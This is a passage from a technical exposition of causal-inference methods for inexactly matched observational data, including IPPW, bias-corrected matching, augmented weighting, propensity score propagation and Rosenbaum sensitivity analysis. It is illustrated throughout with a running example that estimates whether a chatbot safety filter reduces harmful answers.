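In sets of three or more, how the analyst codes the outcome affects the precision of the estimate. Suppose A shares a set with four conversations like B, so that A had a 7/15 chance of being the filtered one and each of the others had 2/15. None of the five would end in harm, with or without the filter. If the analyst codes harm as 1 and a safe answer as 0, every term in the formula is zero, and so is the estimate. If the analyst codes a safe answer as 1 and harm as 0, the estimate is −0.49 when A is the filtered conversation and +0.43 when one of the others is.

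Both codings give the right estimate on average, but the second adds noise because the weights on the filtered and unfiltered sides have different totals. This problem doesn't arise within a pair, where the two weights are always equal. When harms are rare, an operator should therefore code harm as 1. With a harm score from 0 to 10, the analyst can subtract a typical score, fixed in advance, from every outcome. Subtracting a separate prediction for each conversation leads to an augmented version of IPPW, which uses outcome models.

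### The standard error

Zhu and Heng first proposed the estimator in 2023 without a method of inference for the average effect, and Pimentel and Huang derived its variance for constant effects. For effects that vary, Zhu and colleagues adapt Fogarty's approach and treat each set as one observation. With B sets, wᵢ = Bnᵢ/N and Vᵢ = wᵢλ̂ᵢ, the overall estimate is the plain mean of the Vᵢ, and its estimated variance is

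S² = Σ(Vᵢ − λ̂)² / (B(B − 1)).

Like the earlier estimator for matched sets, it is on average too large or exactly right. If the assignments in different sets are independent, the excess is

Σ(wᵢλᵢ − λ)² / (B(B − 1)),

where λᵢ is the true average effect in set i. It is zero if the filter has no effect, or if it has the same effect on everyone and all sets are the same size. With sets of different sizes, even a constant effect produces some excess, because wᵢ varies. The analyst can reduce it with Fogarty's regression.

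In the running example, the match on risk level is exact, so IPPW gives the ordinary estimate of −2.8 percentage points. The weighted effects wᵢλᵢ are −4.8 points in the high-risk sets and −0.8 in the low-risk sets. Because of this difference, the standard error of about 0.52 points is too large, but only by about 1% with 800 sets. The 95% interval is about −3.8 to −1.8 points.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the interval λ̂ ± 1.96S covers the true average effect at least 95% of the time in large samples, if the analyst knows the true probabilities and these conditions hold. The log must record every relevant covariate, and every propensity must lie between δ and 1 − δ. Set sizes and outcomes must stay within fixed limits as the log grows, and assignments in different sets must be independent. Certain averages over the sets, such as the average variance of their estimates, must converge to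 fixed values.

A 0/1 outcome automatically meets the limit on outcomes. Together, the limits on propensities and set sizes keep every pᵢⱼ away from 0 and 1, so no single set dominates the estimate in a long enough log. This protection can be weak in practice. With δ = 0.05, the conditions allow a pair with propensities of 0.95 and 0.05. The less likely assignment in that pair has a probability of 1/362, and if it happened, the pair's difference would count 181 times.

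### Which average it estimates

IPPW estimates the average effect over all units in the matched sets. Under full matching, those units can make up the whole log. Under pair matching, half are filtered conversations and half are their partners, so the target is halfway between the average effects on the treated and the matched untreated units. Zhu and colleagues point out that these two effects can differ when the match is inexact.

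In the 10,000 pairs, about 3.9% of the filtered conversations are high-risk, compared with 2.5% of all 20,000 conversations. Suppose the filter had the effects from the running example, −12 points for high-risk conversations and −0.5 for low-risk ones. The average effect would then be −0.79 points over all the matched conversations and −0.95 over the filtered ones. An operator deciding whether to remove the filter needs the effect on the filtered conversations, but IPPW in this form estimates the effect over all the matched ones.

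Analysts who test the sharp null or assume a constant effect can take the simpler option of discarding the badly matched sets, because an effect that is the same for everyone is the same in the sets that remain. But discarding sets changes which units an average effect covers, as the caliper did in the 10,000 pairs. Zhu and colleagues therefore think that correcting for inexact matching is perhaps the only sensible way to estimate the average effect.

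### When the probabilities are estimates

An analyst who doesn't know the propensity scores has to estimate them and put the resulting probabilities into the formula. If the model for the scores is correct and its estimates stay away from 0 and 1, this plug-in estimate converges to λ as the number of sets grows. How fast it converges depends on how fast the estimated scores converge.

Zhu and colleagues also give a limit on how far the plug-in estimate can be from the one with the true probabilities:

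MΔ/(q₁q₂).

M is the largest possible size of an outcome, Δ is the average absolute error in the probabilities, and q₁ and q₂ are the smallest distances of the true and estimated probabilities from 0 or 1. When harm is rare, the limit can be far larger than the actual bias. For example, if the model gives the high-risk conversation in each of the 500 mismatched pairs a probability of 0.75 instead of 7/9, the limit is 2.5 percentage points, but the actual bias is about 0.07 points. Without any correction, the bias would be 0.5 points.

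The analyst can estimate the standard error in two ways. The simpler way is to put the estimated probabilities into S² and treat them as known. This works with any method of estimating the scores, but no general theorem guarantees the coverage of the interval.

The other uses M-estimation, which finds several unknown quantities at once by solving a system of equations. Some of the equations determine the coefficients θ of the propensity model. In a logistic regression, they require the differences between Z and the fitted score, multiplied by each covariate, to add up to zero. Two more equations define the average outcome with treatment, ν, and without it, ν′. The estimated effect is ν̂ − ν̂′.

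The variance of the whole solution comes from a "sandwich" formula, A⁻¹B(A⁻¹)ᵀ. The matrix A measures how strongly the equations respond to small changes in the unknowns, and B measures how much the contributions to the equations vary from set to set. For the average outcome with treatment, this gives

B_νν − 2cB_θν + cB_θθcᵀ,

before division by the number of sets. Here c measures how errors in the propensity equations carry over to ν̂. The first term is the variance that would apply if the scores were known, and the other two account for their estimation. The middle term can have either sign, so allowing for the uncertainty in the scores can make the interval wider or narrower.

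Zhu and colleagues prove that the interval built with this variance estimator covers the true average effect at least 95% of the time in large samples, even though the scores are estimates. They assume a correct model with a fixed number of coefficients, overlap, no unrecorded confounders and independent sets. The theorem therefore applies to a correct logistic regression but not to flexible methods such as boosted decision trees, for which the analyst has to use the plug-in variance.

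In simulations with a correct logistic propensity model, the plug-in variance and M-estimation gave nearly identical coverage (96.5% and 96.4% in one matching design, 97.5% and 97.4% in another). Neither method protects against a wrong propensity model, because that error shifts the centre of the interval and the two methods affect only its width.

### How it performed in simulations

Zhu and colleagues simulated datasets of 400 units with five covariates. The treatment raised the outcome by 1 on average, but the effect varied between units. They used full matching and kept 1,000 matched datasets per setting in which every covariate had a standardized difference below 0.2, so an operator using that rule would have accepted all of these matches.

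They generated the treatment in three ways. In the first, the log-odds of treatment were a linear function of the covariates, and the analyst fitted the correct logistic regression. The other two used a complicated function with cubes, logarithms and products of covariates. In the second, this function plus some noise determined the log-odds. In the third, a unit received the treatment if the function exceeded a random normal draw. For both, the analyst estimated the scores with XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees.

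The 95% intervals covered the true average effect at these rates:

| Method | Linear, mild caliper | Linear, strict caliper | Second model, no caliper | Second model, caliper | Third model, no caliper | Third model, caliper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, ordinary difference | 74.1% | 93.0% | 59.1% | 76.7% | 50.6% | 68.6% |
| IPPW, estimated scores | 96.4% | 97.4% | 74.3% | 87.1% | 78.6% | 85.4% |
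| IPPW, true scores | 96.4% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Weighting without matching, estimated scores | 79.0% | 76.8% | 60.0% | 58.3% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| Weighting without matching, true scores | 88.9% | 86.2% | 92.2% | 91.6% | 81.3% | 80.0% |

With the correct logistic model and a mild caliper, IPPW reduced the average bias from 0.301 to 0.094, and the intervals were about 11% shorter than the ordinary ones. With boosted trees and no caliper, it reduced the bias only from 0.378 to 0.301 in the second model and from 0.492 to 0.325 in the third. The interval lengths hardly changed.

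The remaining bias is large enough to explain the poor coverage. In the second model without a caliper, the average interval implies a standard error of about 0.22, so a bias of 0.301 is about 1.3 standard errors. An otherwise correct normal interval with that bias would cover the true value about 73% of the time, close to the 74.3% in the simulation. With four times as much data and the same bias, coverage would fall below 25%.

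More data should also improve the trees' estimates, so the bias may shrink. But coverage improves only if the bias shrinks faster than the standard error, and flexible methods often learn the scores more slowly than that.

The rows with true scores show how much the analyst loses by estimating the scores. In the second model, true scores raise coverage to 95%, so better estimates could close almost the whole gap in coverage. Zhu and colleagues suggest improving the estimates in future research. A service whose software assigns the filter with recorded probabilities would already have the true scores.

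The estimators in the last two rows weight each unit by the inverse of its propensity score, without matching. With the same kind of scores, IPPW had better coverage in every setting, probably because an error in the overall level of the scores cancels out of the post-matching probabilities. Without matching, the error changes the weights. For example, if the model gives a filtered conversation a score of 0.04 instead of 0.05, its weight rises from 20 to 25.

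### The bias that true scores leave

IPPW with the true scores should have no bias, according to the proof of unbiasedness. But in the simulations without a caliper, its average bias was 0.119 in the second model and 0.220 in the third.

One likely cause is a rule that Zhu and colleagues use to avoid extreme weights. If any probability in a set is below 0.1 or above 0.9, they replace all the probabilities in that set with mᵢ/nᵢ, the values for an exact match. A pair in which one unit's odds of treatment are more than nine times the other's therefore gets no correction, although such pairs can have the largest bias.

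The rule also prevents any correction in sets with more than ten units. If a set has eleven units and one was treated, the eleven probabilities add up to 1, so they can't all be 0.1 or more. The same applies to sets with one untreated unit. In the running example, the 400 low-risk sets have 20 units each and contain 80% of the log. If the analyst matched on a continuous risk score instead of a high or low label, those sets would have leftover differences, and the rule would leave them all uncorrected.

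Large sets were probably common in the simulations too. In the linear model, the log-odds of treatment have a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the propensity ranges from about 1% to 94% within two standard deviations of the mean. An analyst with a long log can lower the threshold and accept a few larger weights.

For weighting without matching, Zhu and colleagues raise scores below 0.1 to 0.1 and lower scores above 0.9 to 0.9. They say this introduces bias and helps explain why the method's intervals fall short of 95% coverage even when it uses the true scores.

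Another likely cause is Z-dependence, which means that the matched sets depend on which conversations were treated. The proof assumes the matched sets are fixed. In the earlier example with four conversations, suppose the filter has no effect and each conversation's harm equals its propensity score. The expected value is then 0.136 for the ordinary difference and 0.068 for the IPPW estimate, so the correction removes only half of the bias.

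### Farm work and hemoglobin in Zimbabwe

Zhu and colleagues applied the method to the 2015 Demographic and Health Survey of Zimbabwe to study whether agricultural work contributes to chronic kidney disease in men. The survey did not measure kidney function directly, so their outcome was an indirect marker, the level of hemoglobin, which is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.

They sorted 4,688 men into 987 matched sets using age, body mass index, wealth, education, marital status, religion and the share of agricultural workers in the area. The share of agricultural workers had a standardized difference of 1.075 before matching and 0.062 afterwards. After matching, no covariate had a standardized difference above 0.08, which is within even the stricter limit of 0.1.

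| Method | Estimated effect on hemoglobin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting without matching | 0.003 | −0.106 to 0.112 |
| Matching, ordinary difference | −0.056 | −0.195 to 0.083 |
| IPPW | −0.102 | −0.257 to 0.053 |

The correction nearly doubled the estimate from the matched data, from −0.056 to −0.102, even though the usual checks had found little imbalance. Zhu and colleagues describe the result as a much larger effect, but the change is only about 0.6 of the IPPW standard error, and all three intervals include zero. Nobody knows the true effect, so the example can't show whether IPPW removed a bias or added an error from the estimated scores, which again came from XGBoost.

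### The software

The R package RIIM implements the method. According to its manual, *Randomization-Based Inference Under Inexact Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the main function takes the outcomes, treatments and covariates and returns the estimate, its variance, a confidence interval and a table of covariate balance. By default, the function uses full matching with a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations, estimates the scores with XGBoost and sets the threshold for extreme probabilities at 0.1. The user can change the threshold and the caliper. The manual describes the variance estimator as an extension of Fogarty's and lists no option for M-estimation.

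The main function doesn't accept scores from the user, which is inconvenient when a service's filtering probabilities are known. A second function accepts scores and returns the post-matching probabilities for a given match, which the analyst can put into the IPPW formula. A third function covers studies with an instrumental variable.

The manual's example for the second function is a poor template. It trains XGBoost for only two rounds, and each round adjusts the scores only slightly. Because the scores all start at the same value, they may stay too close together and make the correction too weak. The example also selects the wrong range of columns, which leaves the last of its five covariates out of the propensity model.

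CRAN (2026), the main public archive of R packages, removed the package on 12 January 2026 because its maintainer had not fixed installation problems despite reminders. Version 2.0.0 had failed on nine of the 13 combinations of operating system and R version that CRAN tested. In the logged failures, XGBoost rejected the way the package passes it the treatment variable. Older versions remain in CRAN's archive, and the package's README, *RIIM* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues), gives commands for installing it from the code-sharing site GitHub. With either copy, the analyst may need an older version of XGBoost or a small change to the code.

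## Outcome models and other alternatives to reweighting

IPPW depends on the probability that each conversation in a matched set was the filtered one. An analyst who can't estimate those probabilities well may still know which prompts tend to lead to harm. The analyst can then leave the pairs unweighted, predict how much the two conversations in each pair would have differed without the filter, and subtract that prediction from the observed difference.

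### Subtracting the predicted difference

Let μ₀(x) be the average outcome without the filter for conversations with covariates x, and let μ̂₀ be an estimate of it from a regression on the unfiltered conversations. For a filtered conversation i and its unfiltered partner j, the corrected difference is

Yᵢ − Yⱼ − [μ̂₀(xᵢ) − μ̂₀(xⱼ)].

Suppose the filtered conversation's opening prompt had a risk score of 0.83 and a reviewer rated the conversation 3 out of 10 for harm, while its partner had a risk score of 0.79 and a harm rating of 5. The raw difference in harm is −2. If harm without the filter rises by 8 points as risk goes from 0 to 1, the filtered conversation would have scored 8 × 0.04 = 0.32 higher than its partner without the filter. The corrected difference is therefore −2 − 0.32 = −2.32.

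Abadie and Imbens (2002), in *Simple and Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, built a general estimator on this idea, which goes back to work by Rubin and Quade. Every unit, treated or not, gets its M nearest neighbours from the other group, and the same unit can serve as a match many times. For a filtered conversation, the estimate of the missing outcome is

Ỹᵢ(0) = (1/M) Σⱼ [Yⱼ + μ̂₀(xᵢ) − μ̂₀(xⱼ)],

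where j runs over the M matches. For an unfiltered one, Ỹᵢ(1) has the same form with a regression μ̂₁ for outcomes under the filter. The estimated average effect is the mean of Ỹᵢ(1) − Ỹᵢ(0) over all units, with the observed outcome in place of whichever one is not missing. Averaging over only the filtered conversations gives the effect on the treated.

In the study of 10,000 pairs with a useless filter, the filtered group had 278 more high-risk conversations than the unfiltered group. If the regression correctly estimates harm rates of 20% for high-risk conversations and 2% for the others, the correction subtracts 278 × 0.18/10,000, or 0.5 percentage points, which removes all the bias. If it instead estimates the high-risk harm rate as 15%, the correction subtracts only 0.36 points, leaving a bias of 0.14 points.

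Some regression errors, such as every prediction being one point too high, cancel within each matched pair. With that error, an analyst who skipped matching and used the predictions as the missing outcomes would conclude that the useless filter reduced harm by one point. Abadie and Imbens explain that the corrected estimator relies less on the regression because the regression only has to adjust for small covariate differences.

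Abadie and Imbens prove that the correction, with a sufficiently flexible regression, removes the bias in large samples without affecting the variance. In data on a job-training programme, the uncorrected estimates changed a great deal with the number of matches, and a simple version of the correction solved this problem. Their published article, *Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (Abadie and Imbens, 2011), reports simulations modelled on the same data, in which the corrected estimator performed well against both plain matching and regression in bias, root-mean-squared error and coverage.

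If the outcome regression is wrong, the corrected estimator behaves much like plain matching, according to *Matching-Based Nonparametric Estimation of Group Average Treatment Effects* (2025). That is reassuring only when the matches are close, because in a badly matched pair, a regression that predicts less harm from the riskier prompt adds to the bias.

Using more matches per unit brings in more distant matches, so the estimate relies more on the regression. *Rematching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (Hui and Chan, 2026) recommends using a single match for each treated unit, then matching every unused untreated unit to its nearest treated unit. The second step lowers the variance without searching far from each treated unit for extra matches.

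The correction also involves implicit reweighting. Suppose that, for some kind of prompt, there are three filtered conversations for every two unfiltered ones. If each conversation gets one match, an unfiltered conversation of that kind serves as a match 1.5 times on average, which equals the odds of treatment at a propensity score of 0.6. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the number of times a unit serves as a match, divided by the number of matches per unit (M), estimates these odds. Lin, Ding and Han (2021), in *Estimation based on nearest neighbor matching*, use this to rewrite the Abadie–Imbens estimator in a form similar to doubly robust estimators, which combine an outcome model with a model of treatment.

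### Regression on the matched data

Instead of correcting each pair, an analyst can regress the outcome on the treatment and the covariates in the matched data. Guo and Rothenhäusler argue that the main statistical benefit of inexact matching is to make the results of this regression less sensitive to errors in the regression model.

The true average outcome may be linear in the covariates except for a small nonlinear term, h·g(x), where h shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A term of this size is large enough to distort the inference but too small for any specification test to detect reliably. If the analyst fits a linear model, the bias is roughly h times the gap in g(x) that remains between treated and untreated units after linear adjustment. In the full data that gap usually persists, so the bias does not shrink relative to the standard error as the sample grows. Close matching shrinks the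 gap towards zero, and the bias then shrinks faster than the standard error.

Matching also makes the choice of model matter less. Suppose three analysts use the same matched data. One fits a straight line, another includes the bend, and the third includes the bend only if it looks significant. Guo and Rothenhäusler prove that the probability that all three reach the same decision about the null hypothesis approaches 1 as the sample grows. In the full data, only the analyst who includes the bend could expect a reliable p-value.

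For one-to-one pairs, these results require every propensity score to be below one half, because the gap in g(x) remains wherever there are too few untreated units to match. Matching with replacement avoids this shortage by reusing untreated units, and the regression then weights each one by the number of times it is matched. Guo and Rothenhäusler therefore recommend reuse unless there is good reason to believe that no score exceeds one half. Rosenbaum objects that an untreated unit used twice is still only one observation, but his objection concerns precision, whereas reuse here protects against bias.

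They also recommend using the regression's robust standard errors instead of a reshuffling test. If the regression model is right, these standard errors remain valid even when propensities exceed one half, where the regression-adjusted reshuffling test can fail.

### When the effect varies

The theorems cover the sharp null and constant effects, but Guo and Rothenhäusler state that these results don't extend to the weak null. Their model has the same nonlinearity in both potential outcomes, and their regression has a single treatment coefficient. If the effect differs between conversations, that coefficient may average the effects with the wrong weights.

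In the example of the 10,000 pairs, suppose again that the filter lowers the harm rate by 19.5 points in the 500 high-risk conversations and raises it by 0.5 points in the other 19,500. A regression of harm on the filter and the high-risk flag gives less weight to a group in which most conversations received the same treatment. About 78% of the high-risk conversations got the filter, compared with 49% of the low-risk ones. The filter's coefficient is therefore centred at about +0.15 points, although the average effect is zero over all the matched conversations and −0.28 points over the filtered ones.

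Here the analyst can fix this by letting the effect depend on risk. The regression includes the high-risk flag minus its mean, and the product of that centred flag with the treatment. The treatment coefficient is then zero, which is the average of the two group effects weighted by group size. With continuous covariates, how well this works depends on how accurately the model describes the way the effect varies.

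### The logged conversations or a wider population

Guo and Rothenhäusler treat the data as a random sample from a larger population. Abadie and Imbens mostly do the same, though they note that the average effect in the sample can be estimated more precisely than the average effect in the population. Zhu and colleagues make inferences only about the units in the data.

*Variance estimation after matching or re-weighting* (Meng, Smith and Miratrix, 2025) divides the error of a matching estimate of the effect on the treated into bias from mismatched covariates, noise in individual outcomes, and the difference between the treated units in the sample and those in the population. An operator can ignore that difference when estimating what the filter did last month, but not when predicting what it will do next month.

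In the running example, random sampling of conversations adds little uncertainty. The effect is −12 points for four fifths of the 2,000 filtered conversations and −0.5 for the rest, so sampling adds a standard error of about 0.10 points, compared with roughly 1.7 from noise in the outcomes. The larger risk, which these standard errors don't cover, is that next month's conversations will not resemble a random draw from the same population, for example because users have learned a new way around the filter.

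Reusing untreated units also complicates population inference. In simulations by Meng and colleagues, confidence intervals from the wild bootstrap, a leading resampling method, covered the true effect as little as 61% of the time when many treated units shared the same controls. Their variance estimator kept coverage near 95%, but it assumes the bias has already been corrected.

### Adding an outcome model to IPPW

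Zhu and colleagues also combine the two kinds of repair. Their augmented IPPW estimator starts from predictions ĝ₁(x) and ĝ₀(x) of the outcome with and without treatment, then uses the post-matching probabilities to correct the errors in those predictions. For set i, it is

λ̂ᵢ = (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ {ĝ₁(xᵢⱼ) − ĝ₀(xᵢⱼ) + Zᵢⱼ[Yᵢⱼ − ĝ₁(xᵢⱼ)]/pᵢⱼ − (1 − Zᵢⱼ)[Yᵢⱼ − ĝ₀(xᵢⱼ)]/(1 − pᵢⱼ)}.

With the true probabilities, a prediction model fixed in advance can't introduce bias, however inaccurate it is, because the terms that contain its predictions average to zero. The model can still change the variance, and a good one lowers it.

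With estimated probabilities, the estimator is doubly robust, meaning it converges to the average effect if either the probabilities or the outcome predictions converge to the right values. Formally, the outcome predictions have to approach each unit's actual potential outcomes, which no model can achieve when a fifth of otherwise identical prompts lead to harm. In practice, correct average predictions can be enough, because individual deviations cancel over many sets if they are unrelated to the errors in the probabilities.

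If both models are wrong, adding the outcome model can make the estimate worse. Let p̃, g̃₁ and g̃₀ be the wrong values that the estimates approach. Augmentation then changes the bias of IPPW by the average over all units of

(p̃ − Z)[g̃₁/p̃ + g̃₀/(1 − p̃)].

If this term has the same sign as the original bias, the total bias grows. If it has the opposite sign, the bias shrinks unless the term is more than twice as large as the original bias.

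Take the useless filter again, with the model that gives the high-risk conversation in each mismatched pair a probability of 0.75 instead of 7/9. Plain IPPW has a bias of 0.07 points. If the outcome model predicts that harm is D percentage points more common among high-risk conversations, whether filtered or not, the augmented estimator's bias is

(18 − D)/270 points.

The bias is zero if D is 18 points, the true difference. The outcome model reduces the bias as long as D is between 0 and 36 points, so even a crude model can be useful here if it gets the direction right. If it predicts a difference of 48 points, the bias is −0.11 points, and if it wrongly predicts that high-risk prompts are 10 points less likely to end in harm, the bias is +0.10 points. In simulations, Zhu and colleagues likewise found that augmentation could raise or lower the bias, depending on how well the outcome models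 were specified.

### Repeating the analysis with many plausible scores

Propensity score propagation, which Heng and colleagues proposed in January 2026, uses no outcome model. It deals with unknown propensity scores by repeating the analysis with many plausible sets of them. With a flexible method such as boosted trees, the procedure is:

1. Split the units at random into two parts.
2. Fit the propensity model on each part and use it to predict the scores in the other.
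3. Compute a 95% interval for the average effect as if these scores were the true ones.
4. Repeat with new splits, for example 100 times, and report every value that lies in at least one of the intervals.

With a logistic regression, the analyst instead draws new coefficients from a normal distribution centred on the estimates, with their estimated covariance. The outcomes and treatments stay the same in both versions. If at least one run produces scores close enough to the true ones, that run's interval has about the right coverage, and the combined interval contains it.

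Heng and colleagues prove that, for a correct logistic model, the combined interval has at least its stated coverage in large samples if the number of runs grows faster than log N. The theorem for flexible methods needs stronger assumptions, including that some splits give estimates below the range where an estimate based on the true scores would usually fall, and others give estimates above it. This condition would fail if the learner pushed every estimate in the same direction, and more runs might not help.

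The main version weights each unit by the inverse of its propensity score and forms no matched sets, so neither inexact matches nor Z-dependence can bias it. The framework can also be used with other methods that are valid when the propensity scores are known. An analyst could use IPPW in step 3, but that would reintroduce Z-dependence.

Heng and colleagues tested the method on simulated populations of 1,000 units with five covariates, two patterns of treatment effects and two propensity models. They estimated the scores with XGBoost and used 100 runs. The 95% intervals covered the true average effect at these rates:

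| Effects, propensity model | Weighting, estimated scores | Full matching, uncorrected | Propagation | Weighting, true scores | Length of propagation interval relative to true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 57.2% | 2.2% | 99.8% | 94.1% | 1.30 |
| 1, 2 | 56.8% | 14.2% | 100% | 94.1% | 1.43 |
| 2, 1 | 73.9% | 10.0% | 100% | 95.5% | 1.38 |
| 2, 2 | 67.0% | 29.8% | 100% | 94.5% | 1.51 |

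The matched data passed the usual balance checks, with an average absolute standardized difference below 0.035 for every covariate. Propagation restored coverage, but the rates were almost 100%, so its intervals were wider than necessary. In the first setting, raising the number of runs from 100 to 10,000 increased their relative length from 1.30 to 1.69. The comparison did not include IPPW, so it doesn't show which of the two corrections is better.

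To choose the number of runs, Heng and colleagues suggest applying the method to each covariate as if it were the outcome. The treatment can't have changed a covariate fixed beforehand, so an interval that excludes zero signals a problem, and the analyst should add runs. However, wide intervals make this check easier to pass, and adding runs can only widen them.

Their reanalysis of 1,819 American students estimates how starting at a two-year rather than a four-year college affected total years of education. More runs widened the interval, which was −3.32 to 0.02 years with a single set of scores, −3.81 to 0.41 with 100 runs, and −3.95 to 0.88 with 1,000 runs. All 20 covariates passed the check with 100 runs, but that interval is too wide to support much of a conclusion about the students' schooling.

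### Residualized standard errors

Hartman, Hazlett and Sadeghpour (2026), in *Inference with weights*, address how to estimate the standard error of a weighted estimate. The weights can come from propensity scores, matching or a method that balances the covariates directly. The analyst runs a weighted regression of the outcome on the treatment, the centred covariates and their products with the treatment, then takes the robust standard error of the treatment coefficient. This adjustment, which they call residualization, stops variation in the outcome that the covariates predict from counting as noise.

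In simulations and three applications, residualizing the outcome reduced standard errors by up to 30%, about as much as doubling the sample would. The reduction depends on how well the covariates predict the outcome. In the running example, residualizing on risk level would lower the standard error of the average effect only from about 0.54 to 0.52 points, because most conversations end without harm even among high-risk prompts.

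Hartman and colleagues argue that, for the units at hand, the analyst doesn't need to adjust for uncertainty in the weights. This seems to contradict Heng and colleagues, who blame the poor coverage of ordinary weighting on treating estimated scores as known. But residualization assumes that the weights give a consistent estimate, and in the simulations above they were far off. In the first row of the table, the weighted estimate had a bias of 0.179, or nearly 1.9 of its standard errors, which alone would reduce coverage to about 54%. Most of the poor coverage therefore came from centring the interval on a biased estimate, which a better standard error can't fix.

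If the weights balance the covariates exactly, the regression also leaves the estimate unchanged. Matching usually gives only approximate balance. The regression then changes the estimate slightly and is numerically equivalent to a form of augmented weighting.

### Knowing the assignment or knowing the outcome

If a service's software records the probability of filtering each conversation, the analyst should use those probabilities. IPPW then needs no outcome model, although augmentation can improve its precision, and the analyst doesn't have to account for uncertainty in the scores. Outcome models are more useful when the assignment is hard to reconstruct, for example because several teams switched the filter on for different reasons, but a tested classifier predicts well which prompts lead to harm. The analyst can then match with replacement and apply the Abadie–Imbens correction, as long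 as the log records everything that influenced both the teams' choices and the harm.

An operator who has neither kind of knowledge has to learn at least one model from the log, and rare harms make the outcome model harder to learn. The running example's log has 2,000 filtered conversations for learning how the service assigned the filter, but only 156 harmful answers among the unfiltered ones for learning μ₀. Augmented IPPW uses both models and needs only one of them to be right. Propagation is the more cautious choice if the operator distrusts any single set of estimated scores and can accept a wide interval.

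## Confounders that were never recorded

All the corrections so far use recorded covariates, so none of them can reliably remove bias from an unrecorded confounder. Since the log can't show whether such a confounder exists, analysts ask how strong it would have to be to overturn the result. This is called sensitivity analysis, and Rosenbaum's version is the standard for matched studies.

### How strong a hidden factor has to be

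Two conversations with the same recorded covariates may still have had different odds of getting the filter. Rosenbaum's model limits the ratio of those odds to at most Γ:

1/Γ ≤ [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₂/(1 − π₂)] ≤ Γ.

Here π₁ and π₂ are the true probabilities of treatment, given everything that influenced it. If Γ is 1, every conversation in a matched set is equally likely to be treated. When exactly one conversation in a pair was filtered, *A First Course in Causal Inference* shows that the probability that it was the first lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ). For Γ = 2, these bounds are one third and two thirds.

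Suppose a match yields 20 discordant pairs, in which exactly one conversation ended in harm, and that conversation was the unfiltered one in 17 of them. Pairs in which both conversations or neither ended in harm don't affect this test, because swapping their labels changes nothing. Under the sharp null hypothesis that filtering changed no conversation's outcome, the 17 to 3 split depends only on which conversations the service filtered.

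A hidden factor could have produced it. For example, some users may reach the model through an old version of the app that rarely runs the filter, and those users may also be more prone to harm. In the worst case, the harmful conversation in every pair had a chance of Γ/(1 + Γ) of being the unfiltered one. The one-sided p-value is then the probability of at least 17 successes in 20 trials with that chance:

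| Γ | Largest chance that the harmful conversation was unfiltered | Worst-case p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.016 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.060 |

The largest possible p-value reaches 0.05 at a Γ of about 1.91, and the operator reports this threshold with the result. *Matching for balance, pairing for heterogeneity in an observational study* (2014) explains that if every possible p-value at Γ = 1.25 is below 0.05, a bias of that size is too small to explain the result. A hidden bias above the threshold could explain the result, but the threshold is not an estimate of how much bias is actually present.

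The direction of the bias matters too. In the earlier example, an engineer switched the filter on by hand for accounts that a colleague had complained about. If those accounts were riskier, the selection made the filter look less effective than it is, so it can't explain a result in the filter's favour.

With 200 discordant pairs and the same 85% share, the threshold rises to about 4. Collecting more pairs at that share can't raise it above 17/3, or about 5.7, because a hidden factor of that strength would produce an 85% share by itself. Rosenbaum calls this kind of large-sample limit the design sensitivity.

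### What counts as a large Γ

A threshold of 1.91 may mean little without some idea of how strong hidden factors usually are, so analysts usually calibrate Γ against the recorded covariates. They estimate how much each covariate multiplies the odds of filtering when the others are held fixed. If the prompt's language multiplies the odds by 1.3, a hidden factor would have to influence filtering more than language does to reach 1.91.

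Calibration can also give reason for concern. In the running example, the odds of filtering are 4 for high-risk prompts and 1/19 for low-risk ones, a ratio of 76. If the log lacked a confounder as influential as the risk level, a threshold of 1.91 would offer no reassurance. Someone who knows how the service works has to judge whether such an omission is likely. If an engineer always followed an unlogged rule when deciding which prompts to filter, no finite Γ would be large enough to cover that case.

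The comparison is imperfect because it considers only how strongly a factor is related to treatment. The worst case for a given Γ also assumes that the hidden factor predicts the outcome perfectly, which few recorded covariates do. A hidden factor that triples the odds of filtering but is only weakly related to harm causes much less bias than the worst case at Γ = 3.

The same Γ can also allow different amounts of bias in different matched sets. *Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies with Continuous Exposures and Binary Outcomes* (2024) therefore recommends reporting the average total variation distance between the worst-case distribution of treatment assignments in each set and the uniform distribution. In a discordant pair, Γ = 2 can change each conversation's chance of being the filtered one by 17 percentage points. In a set of 20 with one filtered conversation and one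 harmful one, it can lower the harmful conversation's chance of being the filtered one only from 5% to 2.6%, a distance of 2.4 points.

### Counting recorded and unrecorded differences separately

The usual sensitivity analysis starts from equal chances within each set, so Γ has to cover leftover differences in recorded covariates as well as hidden factors. Pimentel and Huang separate the two by starting from the post-matching probabilities. If pᵢ is the probability based on the recorded covariates and uᵢ is a hidden factor between 0 and 1, unit i's chance of having been the treated one becomes

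pᵢΓ^(uᵢ) / Σₖ pₖΓ^(uₖ).

Within a pair, the hidden factor can multiply or divide the recorded odds by at most Γ. For the earlier pair with chances of 7/9 and 2/9, the recorded odds are 3.5 to 1. If Γ = 1.5, the true odds are between 2.33 and 5.25 to 1, so the chance that the first conversation was the filtered one is between 70% and 84%.

Suppose that in each of the 20 discordant pairs, the harmful conversation had the riskier prompt, and the recorded covariates therefore gave it a 55% chance of being the filtered one. A hidden factor would first have to overcome that difference to explain why 17 of the 20 harmful conversations were unfiltered, so the threshold rises from 1.91 to 1.91 × 0.55/0.45, or about 2.33. If the recorded covariates had instead given the harmful conversation a 55% chance of being unfiltered, the threshold would fall to about 1.56.

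Pimentel and Huang prove that the analyst can still find the worst case by considering only hidden factors that equal 0 or 1 and that, within each set, never decrease as the units' contributions to the test statistic increase. The proof assumes that the analyst knows the true propensity scores.

In their study of welders, the correction lowered the threshold from 1.20 to 1.11. In the heart catheter data, the match that used a caliper had a threshold of 1.26 with and without the correction. For the match without a caliper, the correction reduced the estimated effect but also reduced the variance, so the threshold rose from 1.24 to 1.26.

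### The average effect in sets of three or more

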